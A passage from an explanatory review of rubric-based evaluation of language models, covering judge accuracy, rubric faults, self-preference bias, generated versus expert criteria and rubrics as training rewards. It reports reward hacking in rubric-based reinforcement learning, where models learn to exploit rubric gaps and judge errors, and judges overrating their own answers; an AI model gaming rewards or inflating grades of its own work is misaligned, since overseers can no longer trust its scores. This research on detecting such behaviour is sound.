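Removing the criteria made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. When that answer was removed too, agreement fell and scores rose by 0.074 out of 1. The judges could still separate good answers from poor ones on a mathematics question, presumably because they could solve it themselves, but they lost most of that ability on questions they could only check against the official answer. Judges that reasoned for longer stayed closer to the original scores, whereas extra reasoning had hardly mattered when the official answer was available.

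This result supports giving the judge the facts, although 12 exam questions are a small sample. It doesn't show that criteria are unnecessary in general, because most open-ended requests have no official answer for the judge to use.

RubricBench's human criteria often leave more for the judge to work out. One requires a complete piece of code that the user can drop into a program, which a judge can't check without understanding the code. This may be why GPT-4o-mini stayed about 10 points behind the other judges even with human rubrics. Extra ability seems to have mattered little among the stronger judges, since Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better than Gemini-3-Pro.

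### Mistakes with correct criteria

A judge can misapply even a good criterion. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models apply criteria reliably, using 2,458 cases that each paired a human-written criterion with a model output. The outputs were research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding agents at work averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently decided whether each output met its criterion, and the team resolved their disagreements.

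The measure is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria that the judge passes + share of unmet criteria that it fails)

A judge that passes everything scores 50%. The "People" row compares the human labels with the final ones.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
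| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges were close to human accuracy, and a small recent model was not far behind on research reports. The small model did much worse on coding agents, where the evidence may be spread over dozens of steps. Llama-3.1-8B was barely better than chance on reports, so a clear criterion isn't enough if the judge can't find or understand the relevant passage.

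In one coding case, a hidden instruction forbids the assistant from revealing secret keys or mentioning the rule itself. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses but explains that a strict rule prevents it from sharing secrets. The criterion is whether the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing its instructions. The judge passes the response because the assistant kept the key secret, which is good behaviour but not what the criterion tests.

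Small error rates add up over a long rubric. Sharma and colleagues' research rubrics average about 26 criteria, so a judge that is wrong on 5% of them gives each answer one or two wrong verdicts on average. These errors may partly cancel out in the total score, unless the judge tends to err in the same direction. Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so a judge may make more mistakes with an unfiltered rubric.

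Judges seem to be more accurate when they receive one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges on instruction following, found this, and also found that judges were more accurate when they reasoned explicitly. Peng and colleagues likewise found that putting several criteria in one request saves computation but reduces accuracy.

A judge can also assess each criterion correctly and then ignore the results when choosing an answer. In one RubricBench case, the human rubric required a complete replacement for a function that places planets in a game. The judge noted that one answer lacked it, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. Having a program add up the verdicts on each criterion would prevent the judge from switching to a different standard at the end.

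Adding up verdicts doesn't fix every case. Another prompt calls for a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. One answer is a screenplay about a fictional player. The other puts a real player in college football and isn't a screenplay. The judge recognized that both failed the NFL requirement, then chose the first because it met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues count this as an error in weighing the criteria, but a score with equal weights would lead to the same choice. If some requirements are essential, the rubric has to give them more weight or make failing them decisive.

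### Faults in the rubric

A faulty rubric can lead a judge to a wrong verdict. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists eight ways in which a rubric can fail. Three experts developed the list by criticizing 85 human-written and model-written rubrics until they found no new kinds of fault. They also recorded how many of the human-written and how many of the model-written rubrics had each fault.

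| Fault | Meaning | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words like "clear" without saying what counts | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one criterion | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | Requires a factual check without giving the facts or a way to find them | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong thing, or is stricter than the prompt justifies | 63.2% | 20.0% |
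| Missing criteria | Leaves out something the prompt requires | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Redundant | Counts the same requirement more than once | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | Gives good and poor answers similar scores | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | Gives a high score for padding or other superficial features | 0.0% | 13.3% |

Qi and colleagues found that the model-written rubrics were vaguer and worse at separating answers, while the human-written ones were more often too strict or aimed at the wrong thing. In RubricBench, model-written criteria were more often very rigid (12.8% against 7.7%), but the two results may be compatible because RubricBench counted single criteria and Qi and colleagues counted whole rubrics. A rubric with 26 criteria has many more chances to include one that is too strict than a rubric with five. Some of the human-written rubrics also came from Sharma and colleagues,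 who deliberately included requirements that the prompt doesn't state. Graders may disagree about whether such a requirement shows expertise or is excessive.

The percentages also appear to be based on only 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics. The model-written ones come from three methods, some of which aim for general principles, so their vagueness may be due as much to those methods as to models. Judges disagreed with people more when rubrics had more faults, but the correlation was weak (0.16).

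A later version of the taxonomy adds a category for badly chosen weights. In 10 of 48 human-written rubrics, criteria that a panel rated as more necessary tended to have lower weights. Rewording the criteria would not help with this.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied the original taxonomy to medical rubrics. Their main test concerned combined criteria. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. An answer that mentions one sign earns all 6 points, but it would earn only 2 if each sign had its own 2-point criterion. If the combined criterion instead requires all three signs, an answer that mentions two earns nothing, but it would earn 4 points under separate criteria.

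On HealthBench Professional, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the conversations that had them. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 19 points. Across the whole benchmark, splitting both kinds lowered six models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing combined requirements as separate criteria. This makes sense when a good answer should include every part, but it would be a mistake when the parts are alternatives. If either of two drugs is a suitable treatment, an answer that recommends one is correct, but splitting the criterion would give it only half the credit.

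Their results also suggest caution about using models to find these faults. Five models flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of the medical criteria as combining several requirements, and they agreed poorly on which criteria had each kind of fault (kappa of 0.08 to 0.30). They were much more consistent when judging whether answers met the criteria, with agreement of 0.74 to 0.88.

### When the judge grades its own answers

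Fixed criteria don't always stop judges from favouring answers that they wrote themselves, as Pombal, Rei and Martins found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (April 2026). Twelve models answered prompts and graded one another's answers. A program can check the criteria in two of the three test sets, but the judges had to reach their verdicts by reading. IFEval has instructions such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench has tests that code must pass.

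The measure covers only criteria that an answer really failed:

error rate = failed criteria that the judge wrongly passes ÷ all failed criteria

self-preference ratio = error rate on the judge's own answers ÷ average error rate on unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. On IFEval, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were clearly above 1.

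GPT-5 was right in about 97% of all the LiveCodeBench verdicts, so it rarely passed other models' faulty code, which makes the denominator of its ratio small and the ratio large. It may also have missed its own bugs because it misunderstood the problem in the same way when it wrote the code and when it graded it. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, the ratio mostly remained high. But they measured difficulty by how often all 12 judges were wrong, which doesn't rule out a misunderstanding specific to GPT-5. The model's score comes out too high whether or not such a misunderstanding is the cause.

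On HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers between 4 and 5 points too high out of 100, after adjusting for its general leniency. The smallest Gemma model overrated its own answers by almost 11 points, while the Llama models did not favor theirs. The standard was a majority vote of five models because there were no human verdicts, so some of GPT-5's apparent bias could come from cases where it was right and the majority was wrong. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe faults and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. On IFEval, using several judges reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

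*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no self-preference in August. Its main test covered 24 exam questions, including the 12 described earlier. These are the average scores out of 1:

| Judge | GPT-5.6 Luna's answers | Claude Sonnet 5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Both judges scored Claude Sonnet 5's answers slightly higher, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so by the larger margin. If each model favoured its own answers, Claude Sonnet 5 would have given the larger margin.

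The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Sixteen of the 24 exam questions came with official answers, so the judge had less to work out. The LiveCodeBench judges had to trace what a program would do, so their criteria were objective but still hard to apply. The August study also covered only two models, and Pombal and colleagues' results varied widely between models.

Average scores are also a less sensitive measure. The exam answers lost only about 0.13 of the available marks. If a judge wrongly restored 10% of the lost marks for the other model and 20% for itself, its self-preference ratio would be 2, but that preference would raise its own average by only 0.013, which is easy to miss with 24 questions. The August result is good evidence against a large effect under those conditions, but it doesn't contradict the April result.

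Neither study tests a model that both writes the rubric and grades its own answers. Pombal and colleagues used existing instructions, program tests and physicians' criteria. In the August study, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the rubrics from official exam documents and later served as an extra judge, but it wrote none of the answers. RubricBench's judges wrote their own rubrics, but the benchmark was not designed to test how they grade their own answers.

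That untested combination could introduce bias even if every verdict is correct. A model that tends to open talks with a question might write a rubric that requires the coffee talk to open with one, and its own drafts would then correctly pass. To test for this, researchers would need to have several models each write answers, rubrics and verdicts, and then compare every combination. They might find that a model's answers score higher under its own rubric even when another model does the grading.

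## Measuring how well generated criteria stand in for expert ones

Many benchmarks have expert rubrics but, unlike RubricBench, no labels for the answer people preferred. For these, researchers usually compare a generated rubric with the expert one for the same prompt, by matching criteria by meaning or comparing the scores the same answers get under each rubric. In October 2026, Skalnes and colleagues introduced another test, in which they edit an answer until it passes or fails one rubric, then check whether its score under the other also changes.

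They ran the older measures and their own on 105 HealthBench prompts, 15 from each of seven themes, leaving out the benchmark's hardest subset. Qwen3.8-27B, Deepseek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 each wrote rubrics from the prompts alone. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the answers for the editing test. A model reworded criteria that described faults so that passing a criterion was always good, and Gemini 3.8 Flash then judged each criterion by majority vote over three attempts.

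### Matching criteria by meaning

Once someone has decided which criteria match, three figures summarize the result:

precision = generated criteria that match an expert criterion ÷ all generated criteria

recall = expert criteria that match a generated criterion ÷ all expert criteria

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The unmatched rate is 1 minus precision. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a generator can't get a high F1 just by writing a long list.

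Suppose an expert writes four criteria for the coffee talk and a model writes five. Two of the model's criteria, about the limits of the evidence and other explanations for the correlation, match the expert's criterion on cause. A third matches the expert's criterion on big-picture questions. The model's other two criteria and the expert's other two have no match. Precision is 3/5, recall is 2/4, and F1 is (2 × 0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

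*RubricRAG* uses degrees of similarity instead of a yes-or-no match. A model rates every pair of criteria from 0 to 9, and each criterion keeps its best rating:

precision = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ s(gⱼ, eᵢ)

recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(gⱼ, eᵢ)

Here g₁ to gₙ are the generated criteria, e₁ to eₘ are the expert ones, and s is the rating divided by 9.

With this version, an F1 of 0.5 can mean that half the criteria match perfectly and the rest don't match at all, or that every criterion is a vague half-match. Skalnes and colleagues got an F1 of around 0.5 with it, mostly from partial matches. Among Opus-5's criteria that GPT-5.6-Terra's answers passed, 41% had a best rating of 5 or more, but only 3% had a 9.

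The stricter prompt, which lowered F1 to as little as 0.1, counted a match only if one criterion logically implied the other. For example, a criterion about acknowledging the limits of the evidence doesn't match one against presenting a correlation as proof, because a speaker could admit that the survey was small and still claim that coffee causes productivity. The loose definition is reasonable for checking whether a model's criteria cover the right topics, but the strict one is a better test of whether they can replace the expert rubric.

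A small change in the threshold can have a similar effect. In *RubricRAG*, 3% of the criteria written with retrieved examples counted as unmatched at a similarity threshold of 0.1, and 42% at 0.2. Unmatched rates from different papers, including those Zhang and colleagues report for RubricBench, are therefore hard to compare unless the papers define a match the same way.

### Comparing the scores

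Two rubrics can share little wording and still put answers in the same order, which may be all that a grader needs. The rank correlations for Rubricon and *GenRubric* measure this. Both are Spearman's ρ, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's ranks under the two rubrics. Suppose the expert rubric ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E and the generated one ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four answers are one place off, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Both teams then averaged ρ over many prompts.

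The result depends heavily on which answers are compared. When Chen and colleagues kept only the three best answers to each prompt, the correlation dropped for their own generator and also for general models, from 0.43 to 0.17 for GPT-5.2's rubrics and from 0.41 to 0.16 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The full set of eight answers came from models ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, and almost any sensible rubric can separate some of their answers. The lower figures are more relevant to a developer choosing between two strong models.

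*RubricRAG* instead compares scores across prompts, using one physician's answer to each. This tests whether two rubrics agree on which prompts received good answers. They could agree because some questions are harder to answer well than others, even if the generated rubric can't rank several answers to the same question.

Scores can also correlate when the rubrics have no criteria in common. If the generated rubric for the coffee talk covers only delivery and the expert's covers only evidence, the two sets of scores will still rise together, because stronger models tend to do better at both. But a speaker who used the generated rubric to improve a draft would not raise its score on the expert's rubric.

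*RubricRAG* also tests whether generated rubrics score physicians' answers above deliberately poor ones. This test has a different weakness. Skalnes and colleagues found that even the expert rubrics gave the physician's answer the higher score only around 60% of the time. A generated rubric that reproduced every expert verdict would therefore get about 60%. One that got 80% would look better only because it disagreed with the experts' criteria more often.

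Part of the problem is that the physicians' own answers scored low, so Tkachenko and colleagues treated them as examples rather than model solutions. The deliberately poor answers, which models wrote to follow an unrelated rubric, were also not very poor. GPT-5's answers failed only 13% of the expert criteria they would otherwise have passed. Answers from Grok 4.20, the most affected of eight models, failed 37%.

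### Rubrics for reproducing research papers

Matching and score correlation can lead to different conclusions about the same rubrics. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to a task where AI agents try to reproduce a paper's experiments. A judge that compares the paper directly with the agent's code is prone to hallucination, so benchmarks such as PaperBench provide an expert rubric for each paper, which takes a lot of work to write.

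The team turned the rubrics into checklists and tested four ways of generating them with two models. They counted two criteria as a match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeded 0.7, and deliberately did not use a language model to judge matches. To compare scores, they graded about five code repositories per paper with both rubrics, calculated the correlation between the scores for each paper, and averaged the correlations.

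The augmented generation settings brought scores much closer to those from the expert rubrics, and the best one approached the human baseline. The generated rubrics' similarity in meaning to the expert ones improved less. This is probably linked to Hong and colleagues' finding that the generated rubrics were often too fine-grained. An expert might write one criterion about training the model as the paper describes, while a generator writes five about the optimizer, learning rate and so on. Each of the five resembles only part of the expert's criterion and may fall short of the similarity threshold, but a repository could still pass or fail them all for the same reason.

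The generated rubrics also tended to give high scores, which a rank correlation can't detect. If three repositories score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 under the expert rubric and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 under the generated one, ρ is 1. But with a pass mark of 0.6, all three would fail under the expert rubric and pass under the generated one. Lee and colleagues, who followed this approach in their finance tests, compared the size of the scores as well as their order.

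Rank correlations from five repositories are also very noisy. If the two rankings were unrelated, ρ would average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a single paper's result is weak evidence and ρ must be averaged over many papers. The average could also hide differences between fields, since the generated rubrics were less tailored to a paper's subject.

### Editing answers to pass or fail a rubric

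Skalnes and colleagues call their method *interventional transfer*. They return an answer to the model that wrote it, along with one of the rubrics, and list which criteria the answer passes and which it fails. The model must then change the answer as little as possible to make it pass every criterion or fail every one. A judge applies the other rubric to the answer before and after the edit.

For an edit meant to pass the first rubric, the measure is

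transfer = (criteria passed after − criteria passed before) ÷ criteria failed before

and for an edit meant to fail it,

transfer = (criteria failed after − criteria failed before) ÷ criteria passed before

All the counts refer to the other rubric, and the team adds them up over all prompts before dividing.

Suppose an expert rubric has 20 criteria, and an answer passes 12 and fails 8. After an edit to pass the generated rubric, the answer gains two expert criteria and loses one, so it passes 13. Transfer is (13 − 12) ÷ 8, or 12.5%. If the original answer is instead edited to fail the generated rubric, it passes only 5 expert criteria and fails 15. Transfer is then (15 − 8) ÷ 12, or 58%. Transfer would be negative if an answer edited to pass the generated rubric lost more expert criteria than it gained.

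These were the results for GPT-5.6-Terra's answers:

| Edit | Change under the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail every generated criterion | Lost 55–70% of the expert criteria passed before |
| Fail every expert criterion | Lost 40–65% of the generated criteria passed before |
| Pass every generated criterion | With Opus-5's rubrics, gained 11% of the expert criteria failed before; no significant gain with the others |
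| Pass every expert criterion | Significant gain only on Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics, and not significantly larger than on the others |

The older measures did not show this asymmetry. All three generators scored between 0.3 and 0.75 on them, and most differences between generators were not significant. Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics looked mediocre but usable by these measures, yet editing answers to pass them brought no improvement on the expert rubrics.

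The likely explanation is that the two rubrics overlap most on things GPT-5.6-Terra already does. Generated criteria that its answers passed averaged about 4.5 out of 9 for similarity to the closest expert criterion, compared with 3.5 for those they failed. If a question is about chest pain, both a physician and a model would probably require the answer to recommend emergency care, and a strong model rarely leaves that out. The criteria that a good answer fails are more specific to whoever wrote them.

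Results from edits aimed at a single criterion fit this explanation. When the model revised an answer to pass a generated criterion the answer had failed, 82–87% of revisions did not improve the answer on any expert criterion. When it revised an answer to fail a generated criterion the answer had passed, 47–57% of revisions did not make the answer lose any expert criterion. Overlap among criteria in the same rubric also contributes, because a single deletion can make an answer fail several of them. Making an answer fail one expert criterion also made it fail at least one other in the same rubric 53% of the time.

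### Detecting decline and guiding improvement

These results support using generated rubrics to watch for a serious decline in answer quality. If a developer changes a medical chatbot's instructions and its score under a generated rubric falls sharply, the first row of the table suggests that its score under an expert rubric would have fallen sharply too. The second row covers the opposite risk, that answers get much worse by the experts' standard without the generated score showing it. Deepseek-V4-Flash's rubrics were best at detecting such declines, losing about 10 percentage points more of their passed criteria than either of the others.

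The evidence is weaker for small declines in quality, because these edits were meant to make an answer fail every criterion. A chatbot that starts getting one dose wrong has become worse in a way that matters, but it may still pass every generated criterion.

Generated rubrics look much less useful as a guide to improvement. A developer who revises good answers until they pass a generated rubric may raise the score on that rubric a lot while the expert score barely changes. Even with Opus-5's rubrics, the model fixed only about one in nine of the expert criteria it had failed. It would make sense for a developer with expert rubrics for only some prompts to check any apparent improvement against those rubrics before relying on it.

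The asymmetry may depend on which model wrote the answers. Skalnes and colleagues found it with most of the other models they tried, but not with Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. A weak answer may also have more to gain than one from GPT-5.6-Terra, because it probably misses some of the obvious criteria that both rubrics share.

### Limits of edits made by a model

The edits were larger than the instructions asked for. Answers edited to fail the generated rubric shrank to 42% of their original length on average, and those edited to fail the expert rubric shrank to 62%. Deleting more than half of an answer will probably remove some things that only the other rubric requires, so part of the 55–70% loss may come from the amount of text removed, regardless of the criteria. Cutting the same amount of text without targeting any criterion would be a useful control.

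The edits for single criteria reduce this concern, since they left answers at 92% of their original length and still showed the asymmetry. But the comparison remains uneven, because making an answer fail one criterion changed about 60 words and making it pass one changed about 30.

Testing a good criterion by minimally editing answers to meet it may underestimate how much the criterion can help. A model told to change as little as possible may add one sentence that satisfies the criterion's wording. A physician who read the same criterion might realize that the answer had misjudged the patient's situation and rewrite it, which could improve it in several other ways. Length alone brought little benefit here, however. Answers edited to pass the generated rubrics were 46% longer on average but met few additional expert criteria.

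The editing model may also lack the facts needed to meet a criterion. If a generated criterion requires the correct dose without stating it, the model may insert a wrong one. A lenient judge might pass the edited answer on that criterion, but the answer would still fail the expert criterion that names the dose. The low transfer would then reflect the model's missing facts as well as the generated rubric's vagueness.

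### The expert rubric as the standard

All three measures treat the expert rubric as correct, so a good criterion that no expert wrote can count against the generated criteria. It raises the unmatched rate, it can lower the score correlation, and editing an answer to pass it may not raise the answer's score on the expert rubric.

Expert rubrics do overlook important things. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert a single medical error into answers written by OpenAI's o3. There were 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose or a treatment that is unsafe for the patient. The model did not see the rubric's criteria, and both a program and another model checked its edits. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, then examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, each made up of an original answer and its altered version. In 80%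 of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or how the patient should be managed.

Even so, the scores often stayed the same on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical benchmark, LiveMedBench. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored about the same as the safe original. Rubrics worked best when they checked the specific fact that was wrong, and were worse at catching errors their writers could not easily have anticipated.

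In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues applied model-written rubrics based on the relevant facts to 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers. On the hardest pairs, the correct answer won 79% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Without the criteria that checked facts, this fell to 66%, and the share of ties rose from 4% to 39%. So a generated criterion that names the right dose can be valuable even if no physician thought to include it. But if the expert rubric omits the dose, correcting the dose in an answer would not raise its expert score, so the criterion would get no credit under interventional transfer.

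Some expert rubrics are also badly written. Tkachenko and colleagues left out ProfBench's chemistry questions because the expert criteria were vague or hedged, and inconsistent about numerical precision. They also required at least ten expert criteria per prompt on three of their four benchmarks with expert rubrics. These choices are sensible, but the published correlations therefore apply to a selected set of expert rubrics.

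Using people's preferences as the standard can change which generator looks better. In Tkachenko and colleagues' tests, the generator from *OpenRubrics* had the lowest average correlation with expert rubrics, at 0.17, while a generator designed for research reports reached 0.25. On RubricBench's preference labels, however, the *OpenRubrics* generator was right 57.5% of the time and the research-report generator 52.9%, counting only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10. The prompts also differed, so the change of standard may not be the only reason for the reversal.

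Experts can also judge the rubrics directly. Lee and colleagues found that in-house analysts in a blind review preferred the rubrics from FinAutoRubric, the system the team developed. Reviewers can give credit for a useful criterion that no earlier expert wrote. But in-house analysts may share the developers' idea of good financial research, so a review by analysts from other firms would be stronger evidence.

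It's also unclear how high a generated rubric could reasonably score, because two experts would not write identical rubrics. For *PRBench*, an independent expert reviewed each rubric and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This suggests that experts usually accept each other's criteria, but that is much easier than thinking of the same ones. If rubrics written separately by two physicians had an F1 of 0.55 when compared with each other, a model that reached 0.5 would do about as well as another physician.

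Physicians also don't always agree on a criterion. Most of the disagreements that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed are ties between two physicians, so there is no majority to serve as the standard. Hong and colleagues had a human baseline for their rubrics on reproducing papers. To get such a baseline for medical rubrics, researchers could have several physicians independently write criteria for the same prompts, then edit answers to pass one physician's rubric and score them with another's. If those edits also transferred only about 11%, Opus-5's result would look much better.

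## Criteria from different sources as training rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train models, by turning an answer's score into a reward. In GRPO, the usual algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a judge scores each one. The algorithm then compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (answer's score − average score in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

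Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose four drafts of the coffee talk score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Adding a criterion that all four drafts pass would change the scores but not the advantages, so a criterion affects training only when the answers differ on it.

Gaps in criteria matter more in training than in grading. When a grader scores a finished answer, a gap in the rubric matters only if it affects that answer's score. During training, the model writes thousands of answers, and any that exploit a gap earn more reward, so the model learns to keep exploiting it. For example, if a criterion requires the coffee talk to discuss the limits of the evidence, the model may learn to end every talk by saying that more research is needed. Similarly, Skalnes and colleagues found that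 answers edited to pass a generated rubric rarely improved by the experts' standard.

### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term *rubric exploitation* for answers that score well while violating the spirit of the criteria. For example, a stock disclaimer can satisfy a criterion about consulting a healthcare provider without any real thought about safety.

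Some reward hacking exploits the judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on model-written rubrics from RubricHub, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini and medical prompts, all three rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Most of the mistakes were ordinary, such as passing an answer that met only half of a combined criterion.

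A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% checked for errors or unwanted content. People might have minded the extra length less than these models did, but the fall in factual correctness is harder to excuse.

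Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the decline during training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test answers every 20 steps. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, the benchmark built from survey articles, the score Claude gave fell more than 21 points from its peak.

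Their remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. At the 50% setting, Claude's average score late in training rose by 2 points on HealthBench and 7 on ResearchQA. The decline shrank but did not disappear, and peak scores on HealthBench hardly changed. A developer who can occasionally check answers with a stronger judge could get much of the benefit by stopping training early.

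Randomly removing criteria is less effective when several of them state the same requirement. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. The team therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further.

Generic criteria are particularly easy to exploit. A model can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary. No single phrase would satisfy criteria that each name different facts, which is a reason to expect criteria from outside sources to make better rewards.

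### Model-derived and search-based criteria

The most direct test comes from *DR Tulu*, released in November 2025 and revised in 2026. It describes an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for information and writes reports with citations. The team trained the model three times from the same early version, for 500 steps each, using a different kind of rubric each time. One was a general rubric for all questions, covering qualities such as thoroughness and coherence. For the other two, a model wrote criteria for each question, from memory in one case and from search results in the other.

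| Rubric used in training | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Model-derived | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Search-based criteria gave the best average, but only by 1.1 points, and model-derived criteria did slightly better on SQAv2, a set of questions about scientific literature. The lead comes mainly from HealthBench, where it is 3.1 points, probably more than chance variation in the answers would produce. When the team had GPT-4.1 answer the same questions twice, its score on a HealthBench question changed by about 17 points on average, but that much variation would typically shift the average over 1,000 questions by only about half a point. The 0.3-point difference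 on ResearchQA could easily be noise. Even the HealthBench figure calls for some caution, because repeating the training might also give somewhat different results.

All the improvement over the starting model comes from SQAv2. The average score on the other three benchmarks was 48.5 before training, 48.0 after training with search-based criteria and 46.3 after training with model-derived ones. The search-based criteria therefore helped mostly because they lowered performance less than the model-derived ones outside scientific literature, the subject of all the training questions.

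Even on SQAv2, the rubrics may explain little of the gain. Half of that benchmark's score depends on citations, and the team's usual training included a separate reward for good citations during the first 650 steps. If these shorter runs also included that reward, it would help explain why even training with the general rubric raised the score by 7 points.

As expected, more of the search-based criteria stated something specific that the answer should contain, such as the names of two benchmarks. A model classified 56% of them this way, compared with 22% of the model-derived ones. The other criteria in both groups only named a topic to discuss, which an answer can do superficially or with invented facts. Accuracy differed less, with the factual claims in the criteria scoring 0.97 out of 1 with search and 0.94 without.

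The comparison also ran for only 500 steps. The final model trained for 4,000, and some benchmark scores that seemed flat at first rose later. With more training, the gap between the two sources could have grown or closed.

### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric can't cover every habit that a model picks up. In one small experiment, *DR Tulu* trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, with a rubric that only required the answer to mention the first paper on the topic. Some answers contained Python code for analysing an imaginary survey. A rubric updated during training soon penalized irrelevant code, and such answers became less common.

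The full method updates the rubric for each question as follows:

1. Before training, search the web or research papers for the question, and have a model write initial criteria from the results. These stay in the rubric throughout.
2. At each training step, have the model research and answer the question eight times.
3. Show a generator, GPT-4.1, all eight answers, the material they retrieved and the current rubric. It adds criteria for strengths or new information that the rubric misses, and for faults such as copying source text to make citations look accurate.
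4. Score the answers with the initial and added criteria, and update the model.
5. Delete any added criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. Of the rest, keep the five whose scores vary most.

Without the added criteria, the average over three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened over 2,500 steps. Several things could explain the gain, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The generator has material from eight rounds of research instead of one initial search, and it can compare the answers. The rubric also keeps changing, which *Rubric Dropout* suggests is useful in itself.

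The generator does not have to be stronger than the model being trained. When Qwen3-8B, the team's starting model, wrote the added criteria and judged the answers, 1,000 training steps raised the average from 53.9 to 58.3. With GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini in those roles, the average reached 59.6.

*MetaRubric* (2026) also uses the model's errors to revise criteria during training, but preserves what the initial rubric was meant to require. One of its tests deletes the passage that earned credit for a criterion. The judge sometimes still marked the criterion as met, so revising a criterion may not help if the judge doesn't look for evidence. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults before training starts, which could complement either approach.

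### Criteria written with a reference answer

In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a reference answer helps a model write better criteria for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini gave each training answer a single score from 1 to 10, using different guidance in each version of the experiment.

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score after training |
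|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics led to results 3.9 points higher when the model used reference answers to write them. Rubrics written without reference answers still did as well as showing the judge the reference answer directly, so breaking a standard into criteria seems to help even when the criteria contain no expert knowledge.

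The choice of model to write the rubrics mattered almost as much. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and the lowest score among six models was 31.1%. GPT-4o's rubrics were nearly as useful as the physicians'.
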